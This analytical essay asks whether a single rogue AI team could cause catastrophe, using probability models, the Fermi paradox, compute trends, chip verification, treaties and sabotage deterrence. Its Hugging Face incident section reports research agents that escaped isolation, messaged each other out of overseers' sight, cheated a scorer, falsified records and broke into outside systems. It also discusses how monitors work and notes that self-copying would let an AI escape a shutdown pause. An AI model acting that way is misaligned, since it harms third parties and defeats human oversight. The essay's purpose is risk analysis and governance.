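| Gap of 2.8, chances proportional to its cube | 4% | 35% | 8% |

A lead this small offers little protection unless somebody notices the failures. In the most favourable row, the risk is 8% if half the failures expose the attacker and 47% if only one in twenty does.

*Safety Cases* (2024) makes a similar point about the many AI systems that one developer might run. It warns against putting the chance of a disaster at $1-(1-p)^n$, because developers who see one system try to steal its own parameters will watch similar systems more closely. Later attempts are therefore less dangerous than the first, and a clumsy first attempt can make people safer. This is probably the best reason to doubt that a single rogue team would be enough to cause a catastrophe. An AI that develops gradually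 will be capable of failed attacks before successful ones, and its failures will alert people. This will help only if people recognise the failures for what they are and act in time.

### The attack on Hugging Face

There has been one large test of this. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training research models whose agents were often supposed to work alone and without internet access. The agents found ways to leave messages for one another and to get online. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of the company's teams saw some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the people who repaired the system did not realize that agents had been communicating through it. The company restarted its tests of hacking ability, and the agents soon had a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems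 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks and sought data at Hugging Face that would show how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could cheat. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published report, but the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

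Nobody meant to harm Hugging Face. A member of its staff told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI was the mistaken kind of team. It was testing its models to make them safer and wrongly believed it had isolated them. The test harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in it and no chance to refuse it.

The damage was limited. The agents obtained some private data and credentials, and OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew it was responsible. On 19 July an alert at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity, and the same day agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the model mainly responsible, and connected the activity to the Hugging Face break-in the next day. That was more than a week after the attack began and about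 seven weeks after someone first saw agents misbehaving. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report on the incident acknowledges that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI's later findings give some grounds for optimism. Its monitors, which read the agents' written reasoning, were not running on these tests. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. With ChatGPT's instructions and software in place, the agents' tendency to attack the systems around them fell more than a hundredfold. If this is right, the company already had the protection and had only failed to switch it on. But these are OpenAI's own figures, and an attack is easier to catch once you know what it looks like.

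The incident also provides some evidence on whether AIs would restrain one another. Some agents refused to join because they thought the attack was wrong, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly took part, including agents running on two different models. None of them had been assigned to guard anything, so the incident is weak evidence about AIs that developers have trained to monitor others. It does count against assuming that a large group of separate AIs will contain its worst members by default.

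Stronger systems could be harder to detect. These agents acted conspicuously, and the investigators found that they had falsified parts of about 7% of the records examined. They did this mostly in small experiments and to fool the scorer rather than people, but the records would have misled a human reader too. An AI trying to hide from its developers could use the same techniques more effectively. The attack also slowed on 12 July partly because many of the agents had reached the end of their test runs. An AI trying to survive would have had a reason to copy itself elsewhere before then.

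Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause the activity behind any of the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, and it is working towards fully automatic shutdown. Half an hour would have been quick enough to stop agents that took days to work their way through one company, but an AI that could copy itself to outside computers within minutes would escape before the pause.

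## What does the comparison between teams and civilizations show?

People who argue that one rogue team is enough to cause a catastrophe often point to an older puzzle about life in space, where a single exception would also be enough. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues over lunch where all the aliens were. Our galaxy has about 100 billion stars, and many planetary systems are much older than ours. Bostrom (2008) estimates in *Where Are They?* that self-copying spacecraft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years. Yet astronomers have found no sign of anyone, a conflict known as the Fermi paradox. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) gave that name to whatever makes it so rare for lifeless matter to become a civilization visible across space. The filter may lie behind humanity, if life or intelligence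 hardly ever arises, or ahead of it, if civilizations like ours nearly always fail before they spread.

### One exception is enough

One popular explanation for why we see no sign of alien civilizations is that advanced civilizations choose to stay at home. Michael Hart objected in the 1970s that every species, whatever its biology or politics, would have to make this choice at every stage of its history after it learned to travel in space. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) revives Hart's objection and uses the term "monocultural fallacy" for the mistake of applying a motive that might suit one culture of one species to all of them. The explanation would be easier to believe if only a few species ever reached space, but supposing this would concede Hart's conclusion that intelligent life is rare.

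The claim that every team able to build unfriendly AI would refrain has the same form as the claim that every civilization would stay at home. Bostrom writes of civilizations that "it takes but one match to start a fire". He adds that a civilization could stay at home for fifty thousand years and then change its mind, a delay too short to matter on the timescale he is considering.

Hanson also applies the argument inside each civilization. A few individuals can fill a new niche even if nobody else is interested. When imperial China closed itself to exploration, competitors in Europe explored instead. So a civilization will probably spread even if most of its members want to stay, provided the rest are free to leave.

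Writers on internet forums have used this reasoning to test whether AI could be the filter. Raiden (2016), in *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggested that many AIs might be unstable, becoming powerful enough to destroy their makers and then destroying themselves. Raiden thought this explained the paradox better than nuclear war does, because some civilizations would never threaten themselves with nuclear weapons and "it only takes one exception."

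A commenter called turchin held Raiden to the same standard, finding it implausible that 100,000 such AIs would all have fallen into the same trap before launching a self-copying probe. Raiden answered that an explanation only has to work in enough cases to make the silence unsurprising. That is correct, but it helps very little with numbers this large. For even a 50% chance that none of 100,000 AIs launches a probe, each must have about a 99.9993% chance of not launching one.

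### Teams inside civilizations

Suppose that each capable team refrains with probability 0.99, that a civilization has 100 such teams, and that they all decide independently. Say that the civilization *holds* if all its teams refrain. The chance of that is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. For ten civilizations like this, the chances that all of them hold and that at least one holds are

$$0.99^{1000}\approx 0.00004 \quad\text{and}\quad 1-\left(1-0.99^{100}\right)^{10}\approx 0.99.$$

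All ten hold only about 4 times in 100,000, yet it is 99% likely that at least one does.

The first figure matters if going ahead means launching spacecraft that fill the galaxy. The sky then stays empty only if all thousand teams refrain. A preference for staying at home therefore explains the empty sky very poorly, even though each team is almost certain to refrain.

The second figure matters if a team that goes ahead builds something that destroys its own civilization and leaves nothing to see. In that case, the sky stays empty only if every civilization has at least one rogue team. The chance of that is 1%, even though a rogue team will almost certainly destroy at least one civilization.

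For people on Earth, the 37% chance that a single civilization avoids disaster matters most, because humanity has only one civilization and would gain nothing from the survival of another a thousand light years away. A 63% chance of disaster is terrible, but it is far from the certainty that people sometimes infer from the lack of any sign of other civilizations.

These results depend heavily on the number of teams.

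| Teams in each civilization | A given civilization holds | All ten hold | At least one holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 37% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.004% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | practically 0 | 0.04% |

With a thousand teams each, all ten civilizations would almost certainly destroy themselves. Self-destruction could therefore explain the silence if dangerous technology always spreads to enough people before anyone leaves the planet.

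Unfriendly AI could also explain the silence if civilizations fail for a shared reason. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) recommends preferring explanations that need few independent causes. A burst of gamma rays that causes mass extinctions across much of the galaxy could silence many civilizations at once, whereas a nuclear war silences only one. The shared cause could also be a fact about technology. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no one can control AI, and that otherwise each civilization with 100 teams has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The probability that all ten civilizations fail then rises from 1% to about 50%.

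James Miller, another commenter on Raiden's post, thought the shared cause would have to be something that hardly anyone fears. Many people are afraid of AI, so other species might be too, and some of them might decide not to build it. He imagined a quirk of physics that makes building a radio destroy the planet. Raiden replied that AI might work in much the same way if a complicated proof of friendliness convinced most researchers but contained a well-hidden flaw.

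### Warnings and rulers

Civilizations can do almost nothing to help one another refrain. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a warning could take tens of thousands of years to arrive, and a civilization that dies suddenly may not send one. Teams on Earth can learn of one another's accidents within days, as Anthropic learned of OpenAI's. Teams can also report a rival to a government with the power to shut it down, but no authority could stop a civilization from launching a spacecraft.

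Hart's argument is strong because there are billions of stars, and because any civilization has had billions of years to change its mind. Far fewer teams on Earth will ever have to refrain, and for a much shorter time. So it is quite possible for restraint to succeed on Earth, even if it would be absurd to expect it of the whole galaxy.

Miller also pointed out that not every civilization has many decision-makers. He asked what filter would destroy an industrial planet ruled by a king with a thousand-year lifespan, whom he called "King Lee Kuan Yew" after Singapore's first prime minister. Such a king could block research into any technology he chose. In the example above, where each decision-maker refrains with probability 0.99, a civilization with one decision-maker avoids defection 99% of the time, compared with 37% for one with 100 teams. Anyone who thinks civilizations always destroy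 themselves because somebody always defects must explain why a civilization under such a king would destroy itself too.

Rulers would also make it easier to explain the silence as a choice. If each of ten civilizations had a single ruler with a 99% chance of forbidding expansion, there would be about a 90% chance that all ten stayed home. But later rulers would have to keep the ban. A million years would contain a thousand reigns even if each lasted a thousand years. If each ruler had a 99% chance of keeping the ban, the chance of it lasting that long would be only about 4 in 100,000.

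Hanson accepts that a strong central government could be an exception to his argument. The first civilization to expand might have such a government and value an untouched universe so highly that it stopped everyone else from using the stars. But unless it could travel faster than light, it could not reach the others in time, so the stars would stay unused only if most civilizations developed the same preference separately.

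Turchin doubted that a ban would be enough to save even a civilization ruled by a king. Several dangerous technologies might arrive close together and make one another harder to handle. For example, a ruler might want safe AI quickly to protect against engineered diseases, but need as long as possible to make it safe. Having a single ruler also doesn't protect a civilization from that ruler's mistakes, and Bostrom lists a permanent worldwide totalitarian regime among the catastrophes that could ruin humanity's future.

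### How long would civilizations last?

Sotos designed his survival model partly to explain the empty sky. If $E$ people or groups can each end their civilization, and each does so with probability $P$ per year, the chance that the civilization is still active after $y$ years is

$$C(y)=(1-P)^{Ey}.$$

Sotos includes in $E$ only those who can obtain a weapon and deliver it widely enough. For nuclear weapons, he puts $E$ at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Good defences reduce $E$, and machines can count towards it if they control such a weapon.

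Sotos's main result is how quickly a large group of civilizations disappears. Half are gone after the median survival time, three-quarters after twice that time, and so on. After 80 times the median, about one in $10^{24}$ is left, and he estimates that the visible universe has about $10^{24}$ stars. If a million people in each civilization have the means to destroy it, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of using them, the median is about 700 years and only one in $10^{24}$ civilizations survives after 56,000 years.

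The average lifetime cannot exceed $1/(E \times P)$ years, which is 1,000 years in this example. If one new civilization appeared in the galaxy every century, fewer than ten would be active at any time. The model also implies that a civilization with a median lifetime of 700 years has about a 1% chance of ending in its first ten years, which is a large risk even though 700 years sounds distant.

Sotos expects all this to happen before civilizations settle other planets. He argues that any evolved species will suffer from genetic diseases and want to cure them, and that the methods it develops for this will also let it design plagues. Interstellar travel is much harder and less urgent. Once a civilization has spread, the calculation changes, because one attack would no longer reach everyone. In the example, if it takes 7,000 years to settle a second star system, about one civilization in a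 thousand survives long enough to do so.

The weakest part of this explanation is the assumption that every civilization has the same $E$ and $P$ and keeps them for tens of thousands of years. If one civilization in a billion had a perfect defence, or a biology that nobody could attack, $10^{15}$ out of $10^{24}$ civilizations would survive indefinitely. The fragile ones die first, so the survivors are increasingly those that were never in much danger. Sotos has shown how widespread access to a weapon could end almost all civilizations of one kind, but the Great Filter has to eliminate the exceptions too.

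### Would an unfriendly AI leave the sky empty?

An unfriendly AI could still be running after its makers were dead, and it would probably have a use for the energy and materials of other star systems, whereas a plague that killed its makers would leave a quiet planet. Hanson therefore remarked that the disaster that explains the empty sky "can't be an unfriendly super-AI", because astronomers should be able to see such an AI expanding. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015), which began as a forum post in 2012, takes up this remark.

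Yudkowsky agreed that unfriendly AI does not explain why we see no sign of other civilizations, although he has spent much of his career warning about it. In the discussion *What if post-singularity civilizations expand at the speed of light?*, he said that as far as he knew, everyone at his institute had always thought so too. He thought the possibility of AI rapidly improving itself makes the silence more puzzling, whether the AI is friendly or not. Carl Shulman, one of the researchers behind the 2013 race model, found it absurd to blame unfriendly AI for the silence. That explanation replaces the assumption that all biological civilizations decide not to colonize the galaxy with the assumption that all robotic ones decide not to.

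A friendly AI would probably expand as well, since its makers could use the resources. The silence is therefore evidence against both kinds of AI being common, and only weak evidence about which kind civilizations usually build. It also isn't reassuring, because the explanation could be that life hardly ever begins, in which case humanity could still build an unfriendly AI.

An AI might also expand too fast to be seen long before it arrives, which makes an empty sky even harder to interpret. If one started 1,000 light years away and traveled at 99% of the speed of light, its light would reach Earth after 1,000 years and the AI itself about ten years later, so people would have only a decade to notice it. A commenter on Raiden's post suggested that such AIs might be common, and that only civilizations they have not yet reached still exist to wonder why they see no one else. Turchin answered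 that humanity should then exist surprisingly early in the universe's history, and noted that about half of all stars had already formed when the Sun was born.

### AIs that die or stay at home

The astronomer Michael Garrett thinks AI could be the filter after all. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, argues that civilizations develop superintelligent AI long before they can live on several planets, and that this limits their lifetimes to 100 or 200 years. He then uses the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fractions that go on to have planets, life, intelligence and technology, and by the lifetime $L$ of a civilization that sends out radio signals. With optimistic values for the other terms, the number of such civilizations in the galaxy is

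$$N\approx 0.01 \times L,$$

or one to two if $L$ is 100 to 200 years. Radio astronomers could easily have missed so few.

This may explain why radio telescopes have picked up nothing, but it explains much less well why nobody has spread across the galaxy. By Garrett's figures, a new civilization arises every century, or 50 million in the past five billion years. If only one in a million escaped the filter, 50 civilizations would have had time to fill the galaxy. He concedes that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to travelling between the stars.

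Garrett describes two ways AI could end a civilization. Competing groups might give AI control of weapons and start a nuclear war that destroys the machines along with their makers, or a superintelligent AI might kill its makers with a virus. Only the war clearly leaves nobody to expand into space. For the virus to explain the silence, Garrett would also need to say why the surviving AI stays at home or dies.

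Others have proposed such reasons. Besides Raiden's unstable AIs, there might be what Hanson has called *unambitious* AIs, whose goals give them no use for the rest of the universe. Hanson reasoned that anyone who fears human extinction mainly because of the Great Filter should worry much more about these than about unfriendly AI in general. An AI whose only goal was to keep one machine running might kill everyone on Earth to protect that machine and never leave the planet. But most goals are easier to achieve with more energy and materials, and the explanation fails if even one AI is ambitious.

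Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, suggests that falling birth rates end civilizations and that their machines, which never become conscious, stop working after their makers die out. He takes the absence of machine colonies as a sign that machines will not become conscious. But a spacecraft could copy itself without being conscious if it had the right program and equipment.

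Sergey Popov argues that rational AIs would discourage expansion, because people mostly want it for prestige or romance. Ivliev (2026) replies in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that expansion would also be a sensible way to protect knowledge and life against disasters at home. It could also require few resources. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, and a civilization that launched one a year could send one to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years in 10,000 years.

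Such expansion would be much harder to see than giant structures around stars, which weakens Hanson's remark. An unfriendly AI might have spread through part of the galaxy without changing how any star looks. Ivliev still thinks an old civilization of this kind within reach should have left some trace here, and concludes that there probably wasn't one. That seems too confident, since nobody has searched the solar system closely enough to rule out a few small, silent machines. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) argues that astronomers would probably have noticed a living civilization that grew exponentially, but that slow-growing ones could exist unseen.

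### Perhaps there is nobody out there

The silence may need no political or technological explanation. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how treating guesses as known values can create the appearance of a paradox. In its example, the chance that a star produces an intelligent civilization is the product of nine numbers, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If every number is set at its average of 0.1, the chance per star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is about $4\times 10^{-44}$. But if each number is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few very low numbers can make civilizations extremely rare.

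"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" draws values for the Drake equation at random from published estimates and finds about a 30% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that it is alone in the observable universe. According to the paper, the real uncertainty about how life begins is much wider than those estimates suggest. It concludes that pessimism about human survival based on the Fermi paradox is unfounded.

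Self-destruction would account for only a small part of the filter unless it were almost inevitable. There are about a billion trillion ($10^{21}$) stars, so the filter may need to supply 21 factors of ten. Hanson considers it possible, though unlikely, that only one in a million worlds at humanity's stage avoids destroying itself, and even that would supply only six of those factors. He thinks the biological steps that led to intelligence account for most of the rest.

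Bostrom hopes that space probes find Mars completely lifeless. If life had started there independently, its origin would look easy, and the filter would be more likely to lie ahead of humanity. That would be a reason to worry about new technologies in general, but it would be evidence of danger from unfriendly AI in particular only if such AIs nearly always stopped all detectable activity after killing their makers.

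## How many teams could do it, and could they be stopped?

Not every team has to refrain if somebody can stop those that don't. A government on Earth can raid a laboratory or cut off its electricity, whereas nobody could stop a distant civilization from launching a spacecraft.

Imperfect prevention can still help. Suppose each of ten independent teams has a 5% chance of going ahead, and inspectors stop 90% of those that do before they finish. The chance that at least one team goes ahead and isn't stopped falls from 40% to about 5%. With a hundred teams, equally good inspectors would leave a risk of 39%. Prevention is therefore much more promising while few teams can build unfriendly AI.

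### The teams at the frontier

For now, the teams to count are those likely to become capable first. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, covers the five developers that Epoch AI believes had the most computing power in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. All five are American. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* refers to six leading firms in China. That makes eleven candidates, though a secret government project would appear on neither list.

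The leading AI companies have models of similar ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale of ability, on which the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year. The top ten models, which came from several companies, were within about 0.2 units of one another, or a little over four months of progress at that rate.

Joining them is very expensive. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity, more than nine times as much as two years earlier, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI had the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, and Anthropic had the equivalent of more than a million. Epoch AI estimates that one campus serving Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion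 on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

A company that follows the leaders may need to spend much less than they did. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final training of models it released. Most of the rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models it never released. A company that already knows what works could skip many of the experiments. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing in a year. If followers do save on experiments, final training should take a larger share of their computing budgets. It took 23% of MiniMax's, which fits this prediction, but 12% of Z.ai's, which is close to OpenAI's share, so the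 evidence is inconclusive.

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's share at roughly a quarter. New chips also come from few places. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Taiwan as central to their production.

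This concentration makes prevention easier. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, so a government could halt either company by ordering a few suppliers to cut it off. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds that most AI chips are probably used outside the frontier labs, and a team avoiding attention could try to rent some of those.

### How the number grows

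Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The lag may be longer for some dangerous skills, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking ability. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, suggests that public tests also understate the general gap by almost a factor of two.

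One team that publishes its model can therefore give thousands of others the same capability, including teams that could never have paid for the training. The developer cannot take the model back. If the leading closed developers found that their newest models were dangerous, the lag would give them roughly four to eight months to persuade every open developer not to publish an equivalent.

A thief can spread a model without its developer's consent. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could spy on most AI companies with one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program. The messages could help the spy find somebody to bribe or blackmail into copying a model.

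Teams will also need less computing power to train a model of any given ability, as researchers find better methods and better data. If the requirement falls by a factor of $r$ each year, a hundredfold fall takes

$$t=\frac{\ln 100}{\ln r}\ \text{years}.$$

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run used about $5\times10^{26}$ operations. An H100 chip can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second. At 30% of that speed, the run would need about 195,000 chips for 100 days and draw about 280 megawatts. If the computation needed fell a hundredfold, a secret project would need about 2,000 chips and less than 3 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial building could supply.

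| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Time for a hundredfold fall | Chips for the same 100-day run after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 22,000 |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 5,400 |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 760 |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 54 |

The rate of 3 comes from models trained between 2012 and 2023 and covers only the first stage of training. The rate of 6 is the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which first estimates how much ability extra computing power adds when the method stays the same, then attributes the remaining improvement to better methods. The first step used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, and the estimates from each differed so much that the rate could be anywhere from 1, meaning no fall, to 50.

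The two highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. It tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least computing power between 2023 and 2025. The computing power needed fell sixteenfold a year by the median trend and sixtyfold by a weighted average. The post predicts a fall of about twentyfold in the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

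In Epoch AI's data, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, and took about one eighty-sixth as much computing power to train. This suggests that the computing power needed to reach a given score might be falling fast. But Epoch AI labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative, and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently.

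Other critics doubt the size of the trend. A commenter on the forum version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thinks its figures are too high. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the assumptions could change estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

These rates also describe catching up with something that already exists. Whoever builds the first unfriendly AI has to pay full price, while followers benefit from copying leaders. MiniMax, for instance, collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the most important past improvements took a lot of computing power to develop, so restricting the largest clusters would probably slow the fall as well.

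Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 30 notable models above $10^{26}$ operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, although its extreme scenarios for 2030 range from 61 to 528. It expected only 11 new models in 2030 to use at least a tenth as much computing power as the largest. So if danger begins at a fixed level of ability, the number of teams that can reach it may grow quickly even if few teams are at the frontier.

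### Watching the chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes enclosing each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case with a small processor that could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or block forbidden work. Rival blocs could each make one such processor and require both to agree, so that neither bloc would have to trust the other's design.

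The inspectors would have to find chips that somebody had altered, diverted to a secret data centre or manufactured without the extra processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished chip in a thousand very thoroughly. If $n$ chips have been altered, the chance of catching at least one is $1-0.999^n$. This is 63% for 1,000 chips and 86% for the 2,000 in the example above, but only 5% for 54. Sampling therefore works well against a large operation but hardly at all against somebody who wants to smuggle out a finished model, which might take only one compromised chip.

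Old chips are another gap. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100s by the end of 2025, and 2,000 is one in 6,500 of them. Aarne and Petrie want a register of such chips and expect intelligence agencies to look for missing ones. They think it tolerable that some small clusters would escape, because the most powerful models would still need more hardware. That is reasonable at first, but as training needs less computing power, small clusters can do what only large ones could do before.

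States would also need a reason to stay in the scheme. Aarne and Petrie imagine two powers that keep an agreement worth 1 to each. A state that secretly breaks it starts a race. Let $W$ be the value of winning that race, $d$ the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, and $w$ the chance that the cheater wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

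$$W(1-d)\,w<1.$$

If $W$ is 1.5 and $d$ is 10%, a state should cheat only if its chance of winning is above 74%. Quick detection keeps that chance near 50%, since the other side can start racing before the cheater has much of a lead, so the agreement looks stable.

The result depends heavily on how much each state wants to win. The threshold falls to 56% if $W$ is 2 and to 37% if $W$ is 3, and in the second case a state would cheat even without a head start. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most states would rather lose to a human rival than have an AI destroy them. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the original threshold falls from 74% to 68%. The condition has to hold for every member, so one government that sees little danger or badly wants to dominate can break an agreement that suits everyone else.

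The people who run such a system may themselves cheat. The chips would need regular updates approved by several governments. Aarne and Petrie describe a case where all of them approve stricter rules, but one also secretly signs an extension of the old rules and keeps using them in its own data centres. Requiring more signatures for an extension would make this harder, but would also let a small group threaten everyone's use of their chips by refusing to sign. Chips could report which rules they are running, but a government could claim that some of its chips had been lost. A third remedy is to keep each government's signing key in a device that records everything it signs.

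Even one enforcer that nobody can stop raises the overall risk substantially. If inspectors catch 90% of defectors among nine teams but can't stop the tenth because it is their own, the overall risk is 9%, compared with 5% if the tenth were inspected like the others.

### A treaty backed by force

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on their book's website, they argue that no government that understood the threat would want to break the ban, because its own people would die too. They expect a few leaders to misunderstand, so they say the other powers should monitor compliance, make clear that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own survival, and use military force if a country persisted.

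Such a treaty would replace many decision-makers with a few. All eleven companies in the count above are in the United States or China, so two governments could begin a ban. If each government had a 5% chance of secretly going ahead but otherwise stopped everyone under its control, the chance that anyone in the two countries went ahead would be just under 10%, compared with 43% if eleven teams decided independently, each with a 5% chance of going ahead.

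Inspectors could find large data centres fairly easily, but they would also need to find groups of smaller ones training a model together over the internet, which is harder. In April 2026, the MIRI Technical Governance Team published a post on whether such covert projects could undermine a ban.

A long treaty would have to cover research as well as chips. Yudkowsky and Soares hope a treaty could last about as long as the eighty years people have survived with nuclear weapons. But if the computing power needed to build unfriendly AI fell even threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of about 3.5 billion in twenty years. The trend would presumably reach some limit before then, but a ban that let researchers publish better training methods would still get harder to enforce every year.

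Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless government might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think those odds are badly wrong. But the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey and at 10% in its next one. Both figures are much closer to the reckless government's odds than to theirs. Fear alone would keep every government in the treaty only if leaders became far more pessimistic than most experts are.

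The nuclear comparison also helps Yudkowsky and Soares's case less than they suggest. They point out that North Korea broke international law to build nuclear weapons but has never used them, because its leaders don't want to die. A government can keep a bomb for decades without using it, but if they are right about superintelligence, merely building one is fatal. For their purposes, then, North Korea is an example of the treaty failing. They also cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcement. Nobody could do the same to the United States or China, where the leading teams work, without risking nuclear war.

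### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect governments to keep a voluntary moratorium. They argue that armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They propose relying instead on mutual fear, an arrangement they call *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They reason that if one state tries to dominate the world with AI, its rivals will be in danger whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it, so the rivals have reason to sabotage the project first.

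A rival would begin with spying, and could then move up a ladder of increasingly hostile actions:

- secretly degrading a training run, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail
- openly attacking a data centre's computers, cooling or power supply
- bombing the data centre or its power station
- threatening things that have nothing to do with AI.

The project would be hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. They want states to agree on what each step of the ladder means, put data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks one that only runs chatbots.

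This approach requires no trust, and it gives a powerful state a reason to hold back even if it isn't afraid of its own AI. But the saboteur must recognise the dangerous project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AIs designing their own successors might make ten years of progress in one. A rival that took a month to notice the project and decide whether to act would then face an AI ten months further along.

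Secret sabotage also makes a poor warning. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, and Hendrycks and colleagues see this as useful cover for an attacker. But a team that blames its failure on a software bug will fix the bug and try again. Sabotage can deter a team only if the team knows it was attacked, and then it may retaliate.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team responded in April 2025 with a post on the changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* is more pessimistic about sabotage in general. It argues that attacks might start small but could end only when all sides had lost the ability either to race or to attack, and that either outcome would probably mean a catastrophic war.

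MAIM is also meant to deter states with something to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that it would not deter terrorists, and they want governments to keep chips and dangerous models away from them. It would also do little to stop a mistaken team that worked on a small scale, if neither the team nor anyone else thought its project worth attacking.

### Watching people

If the means of catastrophe ever became cheap enough for individuals to use, watching data centres and governments would not be enough. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear explosion from metal, glass and a source of electricity. Millions of people could then have destroyed a city, and at least a few would have wanted to. He thinks that to survive some discoveries of this kind, civilization would need policing so effective that it stopped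 people before they acted, and that to survive others it would need effective global government.

To illustrate the policing that prevention might require, Bostrom describes a "freedom tag" that everyone would have to wear. Its cameras and microphones would record continuously, software would look for signs of forbidden work, and an officer would review anything suspicious. Bostrom is well aware that a government could abuse such a system.

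The tag would detect someone enriching uranium more easily than someone building an AI, because a programmer training a forbidden model looks much like one training a permitted model. False alarms would also be overwhelming. If 1,000 of the world's eight billion people were working on an unfriendly AI, and the software flagged 99% of them and 0.1% of everyone else, it would flag about eight million innocent people, or about 8,000 for each guilty person it caught. Watching only people with access to many chips would greatly reduce the number of false alarms, but that wouldn't work if building the AI took very few chips.

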